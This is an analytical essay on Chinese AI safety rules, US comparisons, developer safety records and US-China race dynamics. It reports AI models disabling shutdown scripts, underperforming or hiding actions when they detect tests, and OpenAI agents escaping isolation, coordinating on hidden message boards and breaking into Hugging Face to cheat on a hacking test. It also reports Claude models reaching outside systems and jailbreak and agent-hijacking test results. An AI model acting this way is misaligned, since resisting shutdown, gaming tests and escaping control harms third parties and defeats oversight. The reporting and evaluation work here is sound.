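Rules on AI companions show how Chinese regulators balance protecting users against the interests of industry. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on April 10, 2026. The rules ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, require parental consent for users under 14, and make companies offer separate modes for different age groups.

Other parts of the final version are weaker than the draft. The draft covered all human-like AI, but the final rules apply only to services that provide "continuous emotional interaction". The draft also required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user considered suicide. Companies now have to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety in China attributes the changes to the difficulty of meeting the original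 demands at scale. Regulators could weaken a rule on catastrophic risk in the same way if it seriously burdened the leading labs.

Chinese regulators turned their attention to AI agents after a program called OpenClaw spread quickly in the country in early 2026. The national cyber emergency centre warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick OpenClaw into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", whose title got more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, according to AI Safety in China.

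In May the CAC and other agencies followed with guidelines, described in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Under these guidelines, developers should be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk alongside familiar security problems such as data poisoning. The term includes failures short of catastrophe, such as an agent deleting a customer's files against instructions.

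### Catastrophic risk in the safety frameworks

The clearest official discussion of catastrophic AI risk is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024. In the first version, TC260's experts wrote that they could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself, seeking power and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version adds that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and makes "preventing loss of control" one of the framework's principles.

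Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, give the fullest account of Framework 2.0 in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). The framework lists nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures. For loss of control, it recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages, and that developers build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for "extreme situations". To keep terrorists from learning how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, it advises developers to leave sensitive material out of training data.

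Some of the countermeasures are weak. For example, TC260 warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but its only proposal for dealing with the spread of flaws from open-source models was that developers assess that risk more carefully. Circuit breakers help if an AI visibly misbehaves on servers its developer controls, but not if it hides its intentions or has already copied itself elsewhere.

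Framework 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels of risk. The grades do not themselves impose duties. TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt them. Within ten days of releasing the framework, it invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

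In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), loss of control is no longer only a possibility for the future. The preface states that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people need to be alert to whether it will outrun their ability to predict and control it. A separate box describes behaviour that industry has reported:

- Some models kept working after users told them to stop, by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
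- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some exploited faults in a test environment, escaped it and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores.

The last description closely matches what OpenAI's agents did in the summer. TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt AI systems and whether safety tests work. American safety researchers have the same worries, and Chinese experts reached them with access to much of the same evidence.

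TC260's framework gives development and safety equal weight, but in the same sentence calls innovation and development the "first priority". It commits to studying common guidelines for catastrophic risks, which implies that they do not yet exist. It also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software, so by its definition, securing that supply would improve AI safety.

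The framework is not legally binding, but it carries some weight because of who wrote it. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 drafted it under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies. Alibaba and Huawei helped with the previous version.

### The leadership and the five-year plan

China's top leaders have also spoken about the danger. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Party's highest body, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely but neglected threat. AI Safety in China reports that he compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can confidently press the accelerator. The comparison presents safety as a condition for moving fast rather than a reason to slow down.

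In July 2026 President Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". He also posed four questions for governments, including "How to get along with thinking machines?" (Xi 2026, *Full text*, official transcript). Two months later, TC260 introduced Framework 3.0 as part of the search for answers to those questions. Wording from China's leaders can therefore reach technical committees quickly, although the committees may only be repeating it to show loyalty.

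In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi immediately paired his support for open-source AI in the same speech with a call to "ensure security and controllability". His support should therefore not be read as indifference to risk. The 2023 measures similarly promise "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster infers that Chinese leaders know these two goals can conflict and insist on having both.

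Some of Chinese officials' concern is about American models. In September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. A government that fears attack by foreign AI has reason to improve its defences, but it may also conclude that it needs equally strong models of its own.

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 puts more emphasis on spreading AI than on restraining it. In October 2025, the Communist Party adopted recommendations for the plan that call for the full rollout of the AI+ programme and, in general terms, for better laws, policies, standards and ethical guidelines on AI. AI+ has numerical targets for adoption, but the governance proposals have none.

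Caixin reported that at a press conference on the plan in November 2026, the state planning agency promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. This was a change of tone from 2025, when legislative plans suggested no hurry, and from April 2026, when two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" and that a comprehensive law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

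Chinese legal scholars have already drafted possible versions of an AI law. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers of foundation models to monitor and assess their systems to prevent "systemic and catastrophic crises", including those caused by loss of control. Another group, at Nanjing University, proposes a 13-page basic law that leaves the details to later regulations. According to AI Safety in China, an eventual law is now more likely to cover extreme risks, but nobody outside government knows when, or whether, it will come.

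### Who tests for catastrophe?

The US and British governments each have an office that examines frontier models. China's nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of existing institutions such as Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how the initiative came largely from researchers. The association has mainly represented China in discussions with foreign experts, and it cannot require companies to submit models.

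At the World AI Conference in July 2025, CnAISDA held the event's first plenary session on AI safety and took over a set of voluntary company commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was absent from the new round of commitments. The conference also produced a global action plan with detailed safety proposals, but AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* found it unclear how anyone would carry them out.

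More of the practical work happens at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In February 2026 it released a new version of its AI safety benchmark, whose plan now includes tests for deception, self-awareness, loss of control and dangerous misuse. But the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these areas, and the first results were about agents that run on phones and other devices. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies are invited to register, so a lab with a worrying model could choose not to sign up.

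*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) describes another state-led benchmark, which addresses data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These consumer problems matter to a bank or a hospital, but solving them would not keep a highly capable model under control.

TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, in March 2026, he urged members to anticipate frontier risks. TC260's priorities for the year, published days later, were more ordinary and included data protection, AI companions and agent safety. A 90-page TC260 report on agents lists 11 threats, most near-term, such as leaks and unauthorised tool use, but it also proposes limits on how independently agents may act.

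In a report summarised by AI Safety in China, researchers at a state-affiliated think tank accepted that a very advanced AI might escape control, but rated this a medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely to happen soon. The report predates the incidents that TC260 described in Framework 3.0, and Chinese experts may have changed their minds since.

### Two readings of the record

Concordia AI takes the more favourable view. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, wrote a *Time* article headlined "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." In *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast, he pointed to compulsory pre-release testing and the labelling rules. Concordia AI has published reports on the state of AI safety in China since 2023, including one in July 2026, and its newsletter has recorded growing official attention to extreme risks. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory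 made a similar case to China Daily (2025), calling the new emphasis on human control in Framework 2.0 a "major leap".

Both have a stake in the system they describe. Concordia AI belongs to TC260's safety working group, which Wang's laboratory helps lead. This gives them knowledge that outsiders lack, but also a reason to present the work as significant.

Sceptics doubt that Beijing and Western researchers mean the same thing by safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals are central to its plans for AI, and calls parts of the official view of safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Under the registration standard, a model counts as safer if it reliably hides the history of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, even though this leaves its users worse informed. Suppressing forbidden topics also gives developers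 little practice in detecting a model that pursues its own aims.

Sheehan and Singer fall between the two camps. They judge that Beijing weighs development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice", and that content control has driven the binding rules. But they see signs that officials are beginning to back symbolic statements with technical work. They expect Chinese agencies to turn advice into standards and regulations much faster than agencies in the United States, where the government's AI risk framework, published in January 2023, is still voluntary.

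The labelling rules support that prediction. Framework 1.0 came out in September 2024. Four months later, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to implement it, and the labelling standards were in force within a year. But Framework 1.0 also covered loss of control, and more than two years later China still has no comparable compulsory test for it. The delay is partly technical, because a label is easy to check, but researchers everywhere are still working out how to test a model that may behave differently when it detects a test.

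China's handling of open-weight models is harder to reconcile with the view that its AI policy is safety-minded. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, found that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models and track their spread. They want a permanent assessment centre and tighter limits on distributing the most capable open models. TC260 itself acknowledges in Framework 3.0 that users can strip an open model's safeguards and that nobody can then repair every copy. Yet Chinese labs continue to release open models, and the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 Chinese models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

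The Party's wish for control gives it a selfish reason to take the risk seriously because, as Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too. The government does not tolerate chatbots that disobey it, so it is unlikely to accept a superintelligence that might, if it believes one is possible. The evidence up to the end of 2026 suggests that many of its advisers believe this, but that the government has not yet made companies act on it.

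### How American rules compare

The United States has no federal equivalent of China's registration system. An American company can launch a chatbot without sending officials its training checks or a list of banned words, and the Constitution would probably prevent the federal government from demanding political conformity. China clearly regulates content earlier and more tightly. The difference is smaller for protections for children and consumers, because several American states have passed their own laws, including California's on companion chatbots.

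California regulates catastrophic AI risk more strictly than China does. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a binding law written specifically for frontier models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, including through a model that evades its developer's control. Large developers must follow the safety policies they publish and report serious incidents to the state. They must also report on risks from models they use only internally, which the Chinese registration rules do not cover.

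SB 53 also carries a small maximum penalty, which Mills puts at $1 million. That is 0.004% of $25 billion, the least Alexander expected a model like GPT-6 to cost. The law lets companies set their own safety standards and gives California no power to block a model, whereas the CAC can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market by refusing to register it. Washington has done something similar only by improvising with export controls, which it used to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5.

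Neither China nor the United States requires a company to get government permission before it trains a dangerous model or uses one for its own research. China's ethics measures come closest because they require a review before a project starts, but the company's own committee usually does the first review.

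## Are Chinese developers less careful than American ones?

Neither government licenses the training of dangerous models, so a lot depends on how careful the companies choose to be. They need to stop people from misusing a model, for example to write malware or plan a biological attack. They also need to stop the model from doing harmful things that nobody asked for, which is what matters for loss of control. Published tests show that Chinese companies are worse at preventing misuse than the leading American ones. The worst known cases of models doing harmful things unasked happened at American companies, but outsiders know very little about what happens inside Chinese ones.

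### How often the models refuse

Testers usually check a model's safeguards against misuse by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it answers. They often repeat the requests with a jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

CAISI, part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that under a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

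CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow these instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. CAISI sent it 30 requests for help with clearly malicious or unauthorised cyberattacks, then repeated them using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. When an automated system kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

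But GLM-5.2 never refused in a second cyber test. CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks from ExploitBench, building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) over as many as 300 messages. The tasks state no criminal purpose, and a model that refused them all would be less useful to defenders, who also write exploits to check whether a flaw is serious. But criminals can also leave out their purpose, so GLM-5.2's refusals mostly stop people who announce that they mean harm.

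GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, and in more detail, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how much they would help an attacker. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April that found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models.

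UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack a simulated company network. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so this test can't show which country's models refuse more.

### What these tests compare

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they can add separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with both safeguards, as the public gets them. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with only their trained refusals, as anyone who downloads them can. It did not test Z.ai's online service, which may have additional filters.

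This is a fair comparison of what an attacker can get from each model, but it is weaker evidence of how well each company trained its model to refuse. Some of the difference between Chinese and American models comes from comparing open models with closed ones.

Artificial Analysis compares models in the same way in a safety index it launched in December. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services and open models locally, without classifiers. It also gives models credit for answering harmless requests on similar subjects, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the top score.

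Developers also choose whether to publish a model's weights, and that choice affects misuse more than any refusal score. Because users can strip an open model's safeguards, CAISI treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse one. Hall points out in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the spread of Chinese open models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. Western companies that publish weights create the same problem, but the most capable open models are Chinese.

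CAISI has a political interest in the outcome. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation also counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is a political concern and has little to do with catastrophic risk. But CAISI published GLM-5.2's good results against hijacking as well as its poor ones, and a British institute co-signed the finding on Kimi K3. CAISI's political interest is therefore a better reason to distrust the headlines about its results than to distrust its measurements.

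A more basic problem is that some models from both countries can detect when they are being tested and may then behave better than usual, so good results on safety tests are becoming weaker evidence. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports research by a lab called Neo Research, which found that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional.

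The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. That is possible, but Neo Research's findings give reason to worry about American models too.

### What Chinese companies promise and publish

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed voluntary AI safety commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious risks and be more open about what the models can and cannot do. The promises resemble those Western companies made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year, but they don't define which test results would make a company hold back a model.

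The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, comes closer to doing so. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release green models normally with continued monitoring, but yellow models need stronger protections and a controlled release. For red models, developers must suspend development, deployment or both. The framework covers misuse and loss of control, including AI systems that deceive their developers or copy themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory has also tested models against it. But companies are not required to follow the framework, and the laboratory does not make the leading Chinese commercial models.

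The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not published safety frameworks of their own. They got some credit for signing commitments, which one reviewer called "generic and used only as a reference". Z.ai and Alibaba also got a little credit for having dedicated safety teams.

Chinese companies rarely publish test results either. By launch, they had published safety results for only nine of the 857 models in SemiAnalysis's count, according to China Economic Review. They may have tested others privately, and many of the models are probably small or minor variants that pose little danger. But Z.ai published no results on cyber abilities or safeguards even for GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models of its time.

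For the index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents and a survey. The panel included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The table shows four of the areas and the overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
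|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | F |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

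The three leading American developers rank well above the three Chinese ones, but nationality does not explain the whole ranking. Elon Musk's xAI ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba. Those two Chinese companies also score better than Meta on current harms, a category that includes safety benchmark results as well as real incidents.

The leading American companies differ most from the Chinese ones in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside checks on those tests. The Future of Life Institute's grades depend heavily on disclosure. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba answered its survey. The institute briefed its review panel on Chinese regulation to reduce bias, but reviewers still called the Chinese companies' reliance on government guidance "complete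 passivity" as a strategy for controlling very advanced AI.

The index does not cover Moonshot, which makes Kimi. Its evidence ends on June 3, 2026, so the panel graded OpenAI before the summer's most serious incident.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with fewer safeguards than it uses for public models. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account.

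The trouble had started in May, while OpenAI was training new research models. Agents that were supposed to work alone, without internet access, found ways to reach the internet through an internal software service, where they also left messages for one another. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a later security incident did not know how important it was.

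On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and resumed testing. By July 8 the agents had a new message board. They then used leaked login details and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers and look for answers to their hacking test.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. OpenAI's security alarm went off three days later, and the company took another day to connect its agents to the attack. An independent investigation by METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

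The test gave the agents a reason to keep looking for a way to cheat. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but thought the grading program would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

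OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. During one run, agents increasingly searched their environment for hidden files and test code, and training then rewarded this cheating. Some agents reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but continued.

After the incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", the company locked away the research model's weights, delayed some training and increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning.

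A refusal test would not have predicted any of this, because no user made a harmful request. The filters that protect OpenAI's public services would not have helped either, since the agents ran inside the company. A developer can therefore be good at blocking misuse and still lose control of its own agents.

### Escapes at other companies

Anthropic has had similar problems on a smaller scale. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside computer systems without permission during hacking tests. An outside company had built the tests, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet, so Claude, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to break out of anything.

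Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames not only the mistake but also two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also mentions a separate incident in which UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic is one of the most safety-conscious developers, yet in one case it took seven months to discover that its model had broken into someone's system. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four cases. The fourth happened in January, and the company found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. It then ran an automated search of about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

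METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At least one Chinese company, Alibaba, has also had an agent act without permission. The Future of Life Institute records the incident, and its reviewers thought Alibaba had dealt with it properly.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

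Anthropic publishes far more about its risks than any Chinese developer. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risks from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, as the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains.

In the report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If a model did have such a flaw, Anthropic thinks its monitoring and other barriers would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

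METR staff reviewed this case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

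Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but asked for only minor changes. The company deserves credit for letting critics publish such a verdict, but the verdict is worrying because, if the models are safe due to their limited ability, they will become less safe as they improve unless the safeguards improve too.

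METR has also questioned Anthropic's claims about the dangers of automated AI research. In February Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. By November METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

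### Misuse, loss of control, or both?

The leading Chinese developers can fairly be called less careful about misuse than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Chinese models have answered more dangerous requests in several tests, and their developers publish fewer results and release weights whose safeguards others can remove. GLM-5.2 shows that a Chinese company can train a model to refuse openly malicious requests fairly well. The contrast with American companies in general is weaker, given xAI's poor grades.

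The evidence on loss of control is much thinner. Chinese companies have published no full safety frameworks and hardly any tests for the relevant behaviour, so they may well be less prepared. But the leading American companies had frameworks, monitoring and large safety teams, and their agents still attacked outside systems. Nobody has reported a comparable attack by Chinese companies' agents, but that does not show that Chinese companies are safer. Their agents may have been too weak to carry one out, or the companies may have failed to notice an attack or chosen not to disclose it.

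The American record also looks worse because American companies have disclosed so much of it. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it kept looking. A company that never searched its transcripts would report fewer incidents, even though its control of its models would be worse.

### Do weaker safeguards make a model more dangerous?

The harm from misuse depends on how often a model helps an attacker and how much harm that help enables. In the 2025 test, DeepSeek's model answered about 12 times as many malicious requests as the American models did. Given the same requests, the American models would cause as much harm only if each of their answers caused about 12 times as much.

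Weak safeguards may make little difference in fields where American models are far ahead. Kimi K3, for example, could not fully exploit any of the browser flaws in ExploitBench, so even perfect refusals would not have prevented any attacks of that kind. But it completed one of its ten attacks on a simulated network, so its weak safeguards already mattered against poorly defended targets.

This protection is also temporary. If open models trail American ones by four to seven months in hacking, people will be able to use the abilities of today's American models without filters in about that time. Defenders can fix known software flaws in the meantime, but they can't protect people from a biological weapon as quickly.

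A safety failure with a frontier model can lead to a more dangerous loss of control than a worse failure with a weaker model. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face because they could find new software flaws, cooperate and keep working for days. A less capable agent might not have got out of its test environment, even with no monitoring at all. For now, the companies most likely to lose control of a very dangerous model are therefore those with the strongest models, which are American. That could change, since OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

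### Would Chinese companies become more careful if they led?

Some of Chinese companies' present habits, such as publishing weights, come partly from being behind and might change if they took the lead, though people who fear a Chinese lead usually assume they wouldn't. A Chinese company with the world's best model could charge for access, which would give it a commercial reason to keep the weights private. Keeping them private would also let it filter requests and cut off dangerous users.

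Companies may also take more care as their models become more dangerous. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that it is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a minor concern. Chinese developers can learn from the failures that OpenAI and Anthropic have described, without repeating them. If Chinese developers took the lead, they would face new kinds of failure first and have less experience of testing for them.

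But being in the lead has not made American companies consistently careful. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and that some made a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic warns that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models faster and with less testing. A Chinese company only a few weeks ahead would face the same pressure.

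## Would China slow down too?

A Western slowdown would be one-sided only if China declined to match it. Opponents of a slowdown usually assume China would decline, and Chinese leaders have not publicly offered to slow down. But Chinese officials worry about losing control of AI. Whether that worry could lead to restraint depends on what they think they would gain by racing.

### Two models of the race

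The assumption that China would race regardless comes from the prisoner's dilemma. Each cell in this table lists the outcome's value to the United States first and to China second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China slows, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by slowing too and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and so does China, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by slowing. Promises do not help, because each side would gain by breaking them.

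Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a different game, which they call a trust dilemma. Other writers call it an assurance game. These are their numbers (their own table has the 2, 0 and the 0, 2 the other way round, which contradicts their explanation):

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

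Racing is still the best response to a rival that races. But if the rival slows, racing has a payoff of only 2 instead of 10, so neither side wants to cheat. Both sides would rather slow down together, and they race only if they don't trust each other.

The trust they need can be quite small. Let p be the probability, in American eyes, that China will slow. Slowing is then worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so slowing is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. For any payoffs of this kind, the condition is

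p > (R − S) / ((R − S) + (B − A))

where B is a side's payoff if both slow, A if it races alone, R if both race and S if it slows alone.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries could cooperate even if their ways of checking on each other were far from perfect. That conclusion depends on how much worse it is to be left behind than to be in a race. If slowing alone were worth −10 instead of 0, the required trust would rise to 58%, and anyone who expects superintelligence to bring military dominance should think that being left behind is very bad. If a race were nearly as bad, at −9, the required trust would fall back to 11%.

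Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would be terrible for everyone in it. They start from their opponents' premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. The technology would also have to improve extremely fast to give such an advantage, leaving little time to learn how to control it. And the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country as well as its enemies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

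Another of their examples shows why leaders' beliefs about the danger to the builder matter. Suppose American leaders are about to build superintelligence and see a 10% chance of losing control of it. They also see a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back, an outcome they consider just as bad. They will build, because 10% is less than 20%. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, they would hold back. Leaders who saw no danger in building would go ahead however small the chance of a Chinese project.

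*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a formal model to explore when self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But most of the slowdowns discussed in 2026 are much milder, and would apply to companies that release a better model every few months. If each new model brings profits and only a little extra danger, the two governments may face a prisoner's dilemma at every step, even if both would like to stop before the last one.

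### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the September summit they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

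The two governments described the deal slightly differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese version refers to an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

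In mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It was also unclear which incidents would count. That matters because OpenAI took days to connect the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, so Washington could not have warned anyone while it was happening.

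Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

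In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but that is hard to reconcile with Trump's speech, and Bessent's narrower account is safer to rely on. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says the two sides will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in the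 overall relationship. They may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

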